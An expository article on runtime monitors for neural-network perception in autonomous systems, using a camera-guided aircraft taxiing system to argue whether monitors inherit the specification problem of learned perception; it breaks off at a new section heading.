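# Whether monitors on learned perception solve the specification problem or only move it

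## Verified controllers, learned perception and runtime monitors

Many autonomous machines use learned perception, in which a machine-learning model, usually a deep neural network, estimates where things are from camera images or other sensor data. Conventional control software then acts on those estimates. Engineers can often prove mathematically that the control software keeps the machine safe, but the proof normally assumes that the estimates are accurate. Nobody knows how to define an accurate reading of an image in terms of pixels, and this is the specification problem for learned perception. A common response is to add a runtime monitor, which checks another component during operation and raises an alarm or blocks its output when something seems wrong. Engineers disagree about how much this helps, because the monitor needs its own standard for what counts as wrong.

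### A proof with a condition in it

Researchers in this field often use the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway by camera. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes Boeing's experimental version, in which a camera on the right wing feeds a neural network called TaxiNet. The network estimates the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A handwritten controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has also demonstrated machine-learning-based taxiing on real runways with a Cessna Caravan, in a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

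The controller is very simple. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) gives it as φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, where φ is the steering angle, p the sideways position and θ the heading error. If we ignore the heading, the safety proof fits in a paragraph. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) treats an aircraft as off one simulated runway when its offset is 10 metres or more. Suppose that a controller working within this limit removes a tenth of the estimated offset at each step, while wind or a slippery surface pushes the aircraft sideways by at most half a metre. If p is the true offset, q is the network's estimate and w is the push, the next offset is p − 0.1q + w. If the perception error, the difference between q and p,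 never exceeds ε = 2 metres, the next offset is at most 0.9|p| + 0.2 + 0.5 metres, which is less than 9.7 metres for any aircraft still on the runway. An aircraft that starts on the runway therefore stays on it for as long as the error stays within ε.

If the network is instead wrong by 6 metres, an aircraft 9.9 metres to the right gets an estimate of 3.9 and a correction of only 0.39 metres. A push of 0.5 metres then takes it to 10.01 metres and off the runway. The controller has done what its designers proved it would do, and the proof is still valid, but the condition it depends on was false.

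A verified controller is one that engineers have proved safe under stated assumptions, including one about perception. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use the standard notation ⟨A, M, P⟩ to mean that component M guarantees property P in any system that satisfies assumption A. Let M₁ be the controller and the physics of the aircraft, M₂ the camera and the network, and P the property of staying on the taxiway. Proving P for the whole system requires showing both ⟨A, M₁, P⟩, that the controller is safe if A holds, and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, that perception satisfies A unconditionally. Existing tools can check the controller. Păsăreanu and colleagues judge a formal check of perception infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the weather precisely enough.

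The same split appears in more recent work. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a "perception contract", a rule that assigns to each true state the set of outputs perception may give there. On the runway that set would be every estimate between p − 2 and p + 2. The contract has to meet two conditions. Correctness means that the controller keeps the system safe whichever permitted output it receives, and engineers can prove that. Conformance means that the real network's outputs do fall inside the permitted sets, and for that they rely on tests against recorded data. (How one works backwards from a controller to a tolerable ε is a separate matter.)

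The unproved half of the argument can matter a lot in practice. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) compared the taxiing aircraft's behavior under ideal vision with its behavior under the actual network. The network caused additional failures, particularly near the left and right edges of the runway, where the aircraft has the least room for a wrong estimate.

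### What the network is supposed to do

A specification states what a component must do, precisely enough that someone can check its behaviour against it. To verify a component is to show that it meets its specification. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes verification as the question "Did we build the system right?" The runway controller has a specification (keep the offset below 10 metres whenever the perception error is at most ε), and the short calculation above verifies a toy version of it.

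"The estimate is within 2 metres of the true offset" is also, up to a point, a specification for the network. It is short and exact, and anyone with a log of surveyed positions could test the network against it. But it refers to the ground truth, the real state of the world, and the network receives only an image. A specification of the task the network performs would have to define the correct offset for each image, or at least define which images are views of a runway. Katz and colleagues ran into this problem. They could easily write down the range of positions and headings to verify, but they note that doing the same for the camera would have required defining every image "in pixel space" that looks like a runway, even though their images were only 8 by 16 grey pixels.

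Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certified Control* that the gap follows from the reason engineers use machine learning for perception, which is that nobody can state the relation between input and output briefly and explicitly. This difficulty does not arise with some sensors. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a human. Its designers can translate this requirement into a rule that compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser senses, because the laser signal relates directly to the requirement. No comparable rule connects the brightness of a camera's pixels to the presence of a pedestrian.

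Developers have data instead. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019) observe in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* that developers commonly treat the labelled data as the specification for vision. The data set of Katz and colleagues, for example, holds 10,000 simulated images from one 200-metre stretch of runway, taken at offsets of up to 11 metres and heading errors of up to 30 degrees, each labelled with its true position. The labels give the right answer for those images, but for all others the developers rely on the network to generalise, and it may not. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) describes trying to provoke unsafe behaviour in a taxiing system at Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, by taking a network trained only on morning images and running it at four in the afternoon.

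Mathematical guarantees can extend somewhat beyond the collected data. Katz and colleagues trained a generative model, a network that produces plausible runway images for any given position, and joined it to the controller network. The combined network takes a position, a heading and two numbers for variation in appearance, few enough inputs for existing verification tools. With those tools, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for the images the generator can produce. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) instead bounded the perception error near the training data, under assumptions about smoothness. Both guarantees are limited by the data and by a claim about what lies close to it.

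Engineers also try to limit the conditions the system will meet. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a taxiing aircraft, *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of a wet runway at dusk with low visibility, no crosswind and a speed of 25 knots. Such an ODD narrows the problem, but "low visibility" is still a description for people and does not translate into a set of images. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) adds that the ODD for complex autonomous systems is often only partly formalised, and that the collected data set implicitly defines the rest.

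All of this bears on assurance, which means confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that failures stay below a stated rate. In commercial aviation, Hobbs and colleagues explain, developers have to deal with any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone can rarely show that a system meets such a demanding rate. Jackson and colleagues cite a figure of 275 million miles of driving to establish with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers, and any change to the code invalidates the miles already driven. Proof would be the obvious alternative if there were a specification to prove the network against.

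### Monitors and the Simplex design

A monitor offers a way to use a component that nobody can verify. It can accept a perception failure, such as a 6-metre error on the runway (a missed alarm), or reject a correct output and stop the aircraft unnecessarily (a false alarm). Either error is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored. As Jackson and colleagues remark, a monitor could prevent every collision by never letting the vehicle move, or avoid all needless interventions by never intervening.

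False alarms can reduce safety by leading people to switch a monitor off. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of an F-16 when it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, and in May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a turn. Hobbs and colleagues report that, during the system's development, one pilot expected pilots to switch it off after a single unnecessary pull-up.

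The best-known architecture built around a monitor is Simplex. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting routine that they cannot verify and a slow one that they can. They run the fast one through an interface that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them. A simple check then tests whether the output is in order. If the check fails, or the fast routine exceeds its time limit, the slow routine sorts the items instead. The result is correct whatever the fast routine does.

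Control is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether a particular steering command is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the system could still recover after the command. It pairs a complex controller that performs well but lacks a proof with a simple, safe one, and uses a monitor and a switch to select which one is in control. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should stay within the range of conditions that a second controller, based on the 747's older control laws, can handle.

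Hobbs and colleagues give the basic algorithm. The monitor computes the state that would follow from the current state and the complex controller's command. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through; otherwise the safe controller acts. The safe set excludes some states in which nothing bad has happened yet. For example, a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is outside the safe set because braking can no longer prevent a crash.

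This design is attractive because the safety argument no longer depends on the complex controller, so developers can retrain or replace that controller without repeating the proof. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the design to systems with deep-learning components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still treats it as the foundation for safety during operation, on the grounds that evidence from before deployment always leaves a gap.

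### What Simplex takes on trust

The algorithm starts from "the current state", which on the runway comes from the network. In the earlier example, the aircraft is at 9.9 metres but the network estimates 3.9. The monitor predicts the next state from 3.9, calculates that it is well within the safe range, and allows the command. Even if the monitor did switch to the safe controller, that controller would steer using the same wrong estimate. Sha's sorting check needs only the list itself to confirm that it is in order, but the monitor would need more than the number 3.9 to detect that it is wrong.

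Jackson and colleagues describe this in terms of the trusted base, the part of a system that must be correct for the system to be safe. In the classic design, only the controller has a simple counterpart. Raw sensor data is converted into controller inputs outside the controller, so the whole perception system, including its neural networks, stays in the trusted base. Hobbs and colleagues describe input checks for stale signals, missing "heartbeats" and values outside a reasonable range. These checks will catch a dead camera, but they would accept an offset of 3.9 metres because it is a reasonable value. Later designs tried to extend the scheme to perception. *Perception Simplex* (2022) adds verifiable obstacle detection and argues that earlier safeguards for control and planning had left gross lapses in perception unaddressed. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) develops that approach further.

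In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove that under suitable conditions a gate can bound the risk of a safety violation for any complex controller, even a hostile one. When the gate's own computation is deterministic, all the statistical risk comes from state estimation. They also prove a limit for any two states that call for different safe decisions. Let δ measure how differently the two states appear to the sensors, from 0 for indistinguishable to 1 for always distinguishable. If ᾱ is the risk that the gate admits an unsafe action and 1 − β is how often it must be useful, then ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1. If snow covers the markings so that the view from 9 metres left matches the view from 9 metres right, δ is 0, and a gate with a 1% risk can be guaranteed to be useful at most 1% of the time. Changing the gate cannot raise this limit;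 that requires a sensor that can tell the two positions apart.

Ordinary runtime verification can measure the state and treat the measurement as ground truth. But Cheng and colleagues write in their 2023 tutorial that ground truth for perception is unavailable during operation, so a monitor has to look for errors indirectly. It can compare one sensor with another, compare the current output with earlier ones, apply background knowledge such as the laws of motion, or examine the network's internal activity. Cofer's taxiing system combined several of these methods, with separate offset estimates from GPS, classical computer vision and inertial sensors, and a check on whether the image resembled the training data. Cofer still asks in his slides whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component.

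Păsăreanu and colleagues met the same difficulty while working on a proof. They found it infeasible to check perception formally, so they proposed monitoring the assumption A at runtime. But A relates the network's estimates to the aircraft's actual positions, and the aircraft carries the network because it does not know its actual position. They suggest either obtaining the position from other sensors or building a stricter monitor that uses only the estimates. In the running example, the missing premise is |q − p| ≤ ε, and the stricter monitor has q but not p. This leaves open whether the monitor's silence shows that the premise holds or only replaces the assumption about ε with one about the monitor.

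## The argument that a monitor inherits the specification problem

The doubt about monitors comes down to an argument that researchers have mostly made in pieces. In full, it runs as follows.

1. The controller's safety proof holds only while the perception error stays within a bound.
2. Nobody can define a correct reading of an image in terms of pixels, so nobody can prove that the network keeps within the bound.
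3. A monitor that makes up for the missing proof has to accept some cases and reject others. Engineers can verify it only if they can specify which cases it should reject.
4. If it should reject wrong estimates, its specification refers to the ground truth. The monitor cannot look up the ground truth during operation, so it has to infer it from sensor data, which is the task nobody could specify.
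5. If it should reject unfamiliar images, its specification refers to a boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images, and nobody can state that boundary in terms of pixels either.
6. In both cases the monitor needs the kind of specification that the network lacked.

Few engineers would dispute the argument's first premises. *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, calls writing a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

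The premise about unfamiliar images reflects what many developers of monitors do. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) compares each new input with records of the network's earlier correct and incorrect decisions, because there is no clear behavioural specification to check the network against. But *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) points out that only the training images themselves clearly belong to the training distribution. Familiarity is also an imperfect guide to error. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane happens to have the features that separate cats from dogs.

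The argument is easier to challenge where it assumes that a monitor must look for either error or unfamiliarity. A monitor could instead check whether two sensors agree, or whether anything solid lies in the vehicle's path. Whether the argument also applies to these checks depends on what engineers have to specify for them.

### Ground truth before and during operation

*CAMUS* (2019), which proposes using simulators to help specify perception, describes the difficulty with ground truth. To state that a car has detected every pedestrian in an image, one has to know whether the image contains pedestrians and where they are. Anyone who could extract this from the image without mistakes "would have already solved the initial problem" of building a safe self-driving car.

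The proposed solution is to generate the images with a simulator, which places the pedestrians before it draws the scene, so their positions are known exactly. *VERIFAI* instead avoids the missing specification by simulating the complete system, including perception, and testing it against a requirement on the whole system. Both methods work before deployment, but on a real road there is no simulator to provide the pedestrians' positions.

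A 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues lists the errors an object detector can make. The detector can miss an object, report one that does not exist, or give a real one the wrong class or size. Each error is a mismatch with the ground truth. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) generally favour runtime checks but name perception as a case where checking may be impossible because "we have no independent knowledge of the world".

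The difficulty returns when engineers try to write down a monitor's rules. Conventional monitors evaluate logical statements about measured quantities, such as whether a speed is below a limit. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "the gripper is holding the object". If the robot works from camera images, a monitor needs an additional classifier or a handmade detector to evaluate this statement. That component makes errors of its own, and a rule about dropping the object may require another component.

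Kapoor and colleagues propose specifying the condition with pictures. An engineer supplies reference images, a pretrained network turns each into a vector, and the monitor measures the distance from the current image's vector to the nearest reference vector. In their example, the reference images show an object that the gripper has not grasped. Over four frames the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.427, passing the threshold of 0.409 in the last frame, when the robot grasps the object. A computer can run this rule, but the engineer must choose the pictures, the network, the distance measure and the threshold, and only tests against ground truth can show that "closer than 0.409" means "not grasped". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* makes the more general point that a monitor is valid only if the representations that turn physical states into observable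 events are correct.

Engineers can, however, use ground truth before operation. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) built monitors that receive only images but must report on physical quantities, such as the clearance around a vehicle. They trained a network to predict the margin by which each safety condition holds, then ran it on recorded episodes with known true states and measured how far it overestimated the margins. During operation, the monitor subtracts a correction large enough to cover the overestimate in 90% of cases and certifies a condition as safe only if the remaining margin is positive.

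Such a monitor can run without ground truth about the clearance. Its 90% figure depends instead on exchangeability, which means roughly that new episodes come from the same source as the recorded ones and that their order does not matter. An engineer who relies on the figure therefore has to know whether today's traffic resembles the recordings. This is a question about familiarity, so the monitor avoids one branch of the argument but is still subject to the other.

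### Why a perfect monitor would solve perception

The claim that monitoring is as hard as perception can be made exact for an ideal monitor. Let x be an image, f(x) the network's answer and Ω(x) the true answer. Guérin and colleagues call the set of images on which f is correct its model scope, and they define the perfect monitor m* as the one that raises an alarm on every image outside the model scope and on no others:

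m*(x) = 1 exactly when f(x) ≠ Ω(x), and m*(x) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose that f is a yes/no classifier for whether an obstacle is on the runway. m* fires exactly when f's output is wrong, and the opposite output must then be correct. Flipping f's output whenever m* fires therefore gives Ω(x) for every image, regardless of how accurate f is. Even if f always outputs "no obstacle", m* fires exactly when there is an obstacle, so m* is itself a perfect obstacle detector.

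The same construction works with an imperfect monitor, but the flipped answer is then wrong exactly when the monitor is. The resulting error rate is the share of all images on which the monitor misses an error or raises a false alarm. Suppose the network is wrong on 1% of images, and the monitor catches half of these errors but raises false alarms on another 2% of images. Flipping then gives an error rate of 0.5% + 2% = 2.5%, which is worse than the network alone. Flipping improves on the network only if the monitor's correct alarms outnumber its false ones. A monitor that fails this test may still be useful if an alarm stops the aircraft instead of flipping the answer. In the example, it would halve the undetected errors but cause many needless stops.

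When there are more than two possible answers, an alarm shows only that f's answer is wrong. To recover the right answer, the monitor must also be able to check answers that f did not give. Suppose engineers have built a checker that takes an image and any proposed offset from the centreline, and accepts the proposal exactly when it is within ε of the true offset.

On a runway 20 metres wide, with ε = 0.5 metres, a simple program can propose 20 candidate offsets, spaced 1 metre apart from −9.5 to 9.5 metres. Every position on the runway is within half a metre of a candidate, so the checker must accept at least one, and any candidate it accepts is an estimate with an error of at most ε. For a range R, the search needs R/(2ε) candidates, rounded up. If the program must also find the heading to within 1.5 degrees over a range of 60 degrees, it needs 20 headings for each offset, or 400 pairs,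 which a computer can still manage. Anyone who could specify and verify such a checker would therefore also have a verified estimator and would not need the network.

Hoxha and colleagues prove a related result for monitors that must check many safety rules. They consider all the rules that can be built from a fixed list of basic conditions using "and" and "or". If a monitor's internal representation is rich enough to give the safety margin for every such rule, it must contain the margin for every basic condition, because each basic condition is itself one of the rules. A monitor that has to check more rules about a scene therefore has to extract more of the information that perception was supposed to provide.

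### Where the reduction stops

A monitor that always alarms misses nothing and is easy to specify and verify, but it doesn't help with perception. Flipping the network's answer at every alarm would always give the opposite answer, and in the search the monitor would reject all 20 candidates. The hard part is keeping both missed alarms and false alarms rare. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) accordingly describes a good monitor as one that increases safety without making the system less available.

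Hoxha and colleagues' tests on recorded traffic from Waymo, the driverless-car company, show how hard it is for a monitor to certify safe moments often and unsafe ones rarely. One safety condition held 96% of the time. Their main monitor certified 85% of all moments as safe, but it also certified 32% of the moments when the condition was false. A second design certified 72% of all moments and 10% of the unsafe ones. A more cautious baseline certified only 2% of the unsafe moments, but just 31% of all moments. All three were calibrated to the same 90% level, which is an average over all moments and so puts little limit on mistakes in the rare unsafe ones.

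The search argument also requires a more accurate checker than monitoring usually does. Suppose that the checker accepts 5% of wrong offsets, and that its mistakes are independent. About 19 of the 20 candidates are wrong, so the chance that it accepts at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%, which would make the search a poor way to locate an aircraft. But suppose the same checker monitors a network that errs on one image in 1,000. If the checker misses 5% of those errors too, only one image in 20,000 leads to an undetected error. It works well as a monitor because the network has already ruled out nearly all the wrong answers.

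Some monitors cannot check arbitrary candidate answers. A monitor that examines one network's internal activity may be able to predict when that network fails without having a way to find the right answer. Guérin and colleagues stress that the model scope, and with it the perfect monitor, changes when engineers replace the network. The search argument does not apply to such monitors when the network has more than two possible answers.

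The reduction also concerns the information in a checker's verdicts, not the computation needed to produce them. Twenty or 400 candidates are easy to try, but a street scene with ten objects, each in one of 400 positions, has about 10²⁶ possible descriptions. Checking one description could take far less computation than any search for the right one. Checking is also easier than finding an answer in sorting, the example used earlier to introduce Simplex. But engineers can state what a sorted list is, whereas the checker for street scenes still refers to Ω.

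Some theorems extend the reduction to less perfect monitors. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) considers images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Suppose a detector either rejects or correctly classifies every image altered by up to a certain amount. Tramèr proves that it can be turned into a classifier that correctly labels images altered by up to half that amount. When the detector rejects an image, the classifier searches for a nearby image that the detector accepts and uses that image's label. This search is too slow to be practical, but it requires no additional training data. For 12 of the 14 published detection methods that Tramèr examined, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best then known, which is a reason to doubt those results. The theorem requires the detector to classify unaltered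 images correctly, which rules out a detector that rejects everything.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) study a classifier's average accuracy after conditions change. They suppose that engineers know everything about the old conditions, including the right answers, and exactly which images occur in the new ones, but not the right answers for those images. They prove that the engineers can determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if their assumptions about the change also determine the right answers.

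Suppose an airport's painted centreline lies three metres to one side of the runway's true centre. The images could look just like those from other airports, but a network that relies on the line would misplace the centre by three metres. Nobody could detect this error from the images, however many there were, without also surveying the aircraft's positions.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every kind of change, but a method can still work for common ones. Garg and colleagues' own method chooses a confidence threshold on the old data and predicts the new accuracy from the share of new examples above it. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across various image and text datasets. An engineer who uses it still assumes that the next change will resemble those tested.

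### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive monitors

Jackson and colleagues describe a similar difficulty. They argue that a monitor for a self-driving car should be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive, but that a conventional monitor, which interprets sensor data for itself, cannot be all three at once. A verifiable monitor is small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing. A tolerant monitor intervenes only when the car's proposed action would be a safety risk. A sensitive monitor keeps the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions, and one that merely softens a collision it could have prevented is not sensitive enough.

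The argument is that a monitor can ignore harmless objects and still catch real hazards only if it can tell them apart, which takes sophisticated perception that is too complex to verify. The example given is a laser scanner in falling snow. A simple monitor might brake when 10% of the laser points come back from nearby, but it would then miss a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view. With a much lower threshold, the car would brake for snowflakes. A filter that separates snow from solid objects would help, but engineers would then have to verify the filter.

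Existing systems fit this pattern. Jackson and colleagues say automatic emergency braking, which uses radar to detect a car close in front, is not sensitive enough because it may brake too late. Bloomfield and Rushby report tests by the American Automobile Association in which current emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing against side-on collisions at intersections. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety applies explicit rules for safe driving to the output of the car's full perception system. It can be tolerant and sensitive, but verifying it would require verifying the perception system.

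Other authors describe the same conflict. Ferreira and colleagues consider an emergency brake that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser signal does not contain enough information to tell the two apart, and stopping for everything would make the car much less usable. Camera images contain that information, but only as pixel values, which brings back the original problem. Bloomfield and Rushby say they are "torn" between simple guards that engineers could assure but whose interventions may be unacceptably crude, and better guards that nobody can assure because they rely on machine learning.

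All of this makes the claim plausible but does not prove it. Jackson and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the paper that the classic monitor "fails to satisfy all three properties", and later changed this to "unlikely to satisfy". A proof would have to set numerical limits for missed and false alarms, then show that any program within those limits is too complex to verify. Jackson and colleagues do neither, and the second step would depend on the verification tools available at the time. A monitor can also satisfy the properties to different degrees. Richmond (2020), in *“Certified Control” Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis on the same project, writes of a monitor achieving its aims "to a reasonable degree".

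The claim cannot hold for every machine. The laser rule for the factory robot described earlier is simple to verify, and stopping for every obstacle may be acceptable in a factory. Jackson and colleagues restrict their claim to autonomous cars, where harmless objects are more varied and needless braking is dangerous.

Wan and colleagues proved a limit for runtime gates, but it applies only when the sensors cannot reliably tell two states apart. When the sensors can, using the difference might still require a very complicated program, and on this question Jackson and colleagues rely on examples and engineering judgement. Their design avoids the problem by having the untrusted main system select laser readings that show a clear path, so the monitor only has to check them.

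### Who monitors the monitor

If engineers cannot verify a monitor, they could add a second one to watch the first. The second would also need a specification, and if it worked the same way as the first, it would need a third monitor to watch it. Adding more monitors of the same kind never ends this regress, because the last one is always unverified.

One way to avoid inheriting the specification problem is to find a monitor with a specification that engineers can write and check. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the aircraft's position without learned perception. For harder cases, they envisage layers of guards, each simpler than the last or different in design, with a conventionally engineered guard as the final layer.

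Engineers can also end the regress by testing the monitor on labelled data, counting its missed alarms and accepting the resulting rate without adding another monitor. The argument then depends on future operation resembling the test data, as it did for Hoxha and colleagues' monitors.

A third possibility is that the regress ends in an assumption people are willing to accept, for example that a camera and a radar will not fail in the same way at the same moment. Every safety argument relies on some unproven assumption. The proof for the runway controller, for instance, already assumed that wind and a slippery surface push the aircraft by at most half a metre per step. The regress alone therefore does not defeat monitoring, but engineers still have to show that their final assumption is easier to justify than the original one, that the network is accurate.

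### Three conclusions that need different evidence

Critics may draw any of three conclusions from the argument, and these differ a great deal in strength.

Any monitor that looks for error or unfamiliarity has at least a specification problem of its own. An experiment by Miao and colleagues illustrates this. They used 54 simulated driving scenarios to test a device that corrects perception during operation instead of raising an alarm. With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 safely. With learned perception, it completed only 9 and collided or left its lane in the other 45. The correction prevented these failures in 33 of the 45. In the remaining 12, the network's outputs fell outside the perception contract that Miao and colleagues had built from data. This broke the conformance assumption, so the method's safety theorem did not apply. Its guarantee therefore depended on the accuracy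 of the contract.

A stronger conclusion is that the monitor's problem is as hard as the original one. The reductions support this for a monitor that almost never misses an error or raises a false alarm, especially if it can check any proposed answer. They support it much less when engineers can tolerate frequent false alarms, or when the monitor has a narrower task than the network. For example, a monitor that only checks whether the next 50 metres of road are clear does not need to identify everything beside the road. To refute the conclusion for a particular system, engineers would have to write and check a specification for its monitor that they could not have written for the network.

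The difficulty of specifying a monitor does not imply that it adds no assurance. Jackson and colleagues come close to that conclusion when they write that an unverifiable monitor brings "no significant benefit in terms of confidence", apart from the limited value of having a second, different implementation. But assurance concerns failure rates, so it depends on whether engineers can justify a figure for the share of perception failures the monitor misses. Suppose they have good evidence that perception fails at most once in 10,000 uses and that the monitor misses at most a tenth of those failures. They can then claim that at most one use in 100,000 has an undetected failure, even if nobody can define a correct image reading.

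If developers know only that the monitor caught many of the failures they tried, the system may well be safer, but they cannot yet claim a lower failure rate. Miao and colleagues' 33 rescued scenarios are evidence of greater safety in simulation, but assurance would require a bound on how often the conformance assumption fails on real roads. A monitor can also make the system less safe. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that its checks and the actions they trigger add complexity and can introduce new failures.

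## Monitors that check whether perception error is within bounds

A controller does not need perfectly correct readings of an image, and engineers can calculate how wrong an estimate may be before the aircraft is in danger. The calculation uses only the controller, a model of the aircraft and the safety requirement, so it needs no images. This partly answers critics of error-detecting monitors who say that nobody can define a correct reading. They also say that nobody can check a reading without the ground truth.

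### Working backwards from the controller

In the runway example, an aircraft at offset p moves in one step to an offset of at most 0.9|p| + 0.1ε + 0.5 metres, where ε is the largest perception error. An aircraft on the runway has |p| below 10, so its next offset is below 9.5 + 0.1ε, which keeps it on the runway as long as ε is at most 5. The 2-metre bound assumed earlier was stricter than necessary, and the 6-metre error that took the aircraft off the runway was just over this limit.

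Even a 5-metre error bound is stricter than necessary at most positions. At an offset of 9 metres, the same inequality allows an error of almost 14 metres. At 3 metres it allows almost 68, which on a 20-metre runway permits any reading. The least demanding assumption that keeps the aircraft safe therefore depends on the aircraft's position.

Păsăreanu and colleagues compute such an assumption automatically for TaxiNet. They require the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centreline and its heading within 35 degrees of the line. Their simplest model divides the taxiway lengthwise into a left, a centre and a right strip, and the heading into left, straight and right. The controller reads the estimated strip and heading, then orders the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. The computation has six steps:

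1. Leave out the camera and the network, and let the estimates take any value, however wrong.
2. Combine the models of the controller and the aircraft, and add an error state that the system enters when it breaks a safety requirement.
3. Choose which events the assumption may mention, such as true positions and estimates, and hide the rest.
4. Follow every sequence of visible events and list the states the system could then be in. If the list includes the error state, count the whole sequence as an error.
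5. Allow any sequence that the system can never produce, since it does no harm.
6. Delete the error state and every step that leads to it.

What remains is called the weakest assumption. A perception component keeps the modelled aircraft safe if and only if it satisfies this assumption.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also break the assumption down into rules for single readings. One rule covers an aircraft more than 2.7 metres to the right of the centreline and heading more than 11.66 degrees to the right. Of the network's nine possible readings, the rule permits three: centre strip and heading right, right strip and straight, or right strip and heading right. Each makes the controller turn left. The other six would make it go straight or turn further right, and either breaks a safety requirement. Two of the three permitted readings are wrong but harmless, because they lead to the same command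 as the correct one.

These rules are a specification for perception. Engineers can derive them without training data, read them, and test the network against them on labelled images. The rules also don't require anyone to define a runway in pixels, because they refer only to positions and estimates. But each rule depends on the aircraft's true position, which is not available while the aircraft is taxiing.

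### A monitor that sees only the estimates

Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore generate a second version of the assumption that uses only the estimates. They prove that hiding the true positions can only make the assumption stricter and may leave no acceptable sequence of estimates. For TaxiNet, some sequences remain, and the resulting monitor needs no ground truth. This is surprising at first, because the method allows the estimates to be unrelated to the aircraft's position.

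The monitor's size shows that it is in effect doing dead reckoning. With three strips it has 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 strips, which give 303 possible readings, it has 301 states against 92,709, and the computation takes 82 seconds. All the published sizes equal 3n − 2, where n is the number of strips, and this is also the number of combinations of strip and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. The monitor can follow the aircraft's position through the model because it starts from a known position, in the centre and pointing straight ahead, and each estimate determines a command.

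Suppose the aircraft is in the centre strip and the network wrongly reports the left strip. The controller turns right, which in the model puts the aircraft in the right strip, heading right. The monitor accepts this error because the aircraft can still recover. If the network then reports the centre strip and a straight heading, the controller would keep the aircraft on its current heading and take it off the taxiway, so the monitor raises an alarm.

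The monitor uses the model of the aircraft's motion in place of the ground truth, and this model contains no wind. Suppose a crosswind has pushed the aircraft into the right strip while the monitor still places it in the centre. If the network now reports the left strip, the monitor accepts the reading as before, and the right turn takes the aircraft off the taxiway. Engineers could add wind to the model, but the monitor would then have to reject any estimate that is unsafe for one of the positions the aircraft might be in. The estimates don't narrow down these positions, so the range could widen with every step until no estimate was acceptable.

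Even without wind, the monitor often raises an alarm. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images from their industrial partner and used those errors to calculate how often alarms would occur. The probability of at least one alarm approaches 1 as the taxi run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. Păsăreanu's slides, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, report an average error on those images of about 1.2 metres in position and 7.9 degrees in heading.

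Engineers can therefore check a derived bound without measuring the aircraft's true position if its motion is predictable enough for them to infer that position. Otherwise they need other evidence about the size of the error, and most methods get it from recordings for which the true values are known.

### Monitors trained to predict errors

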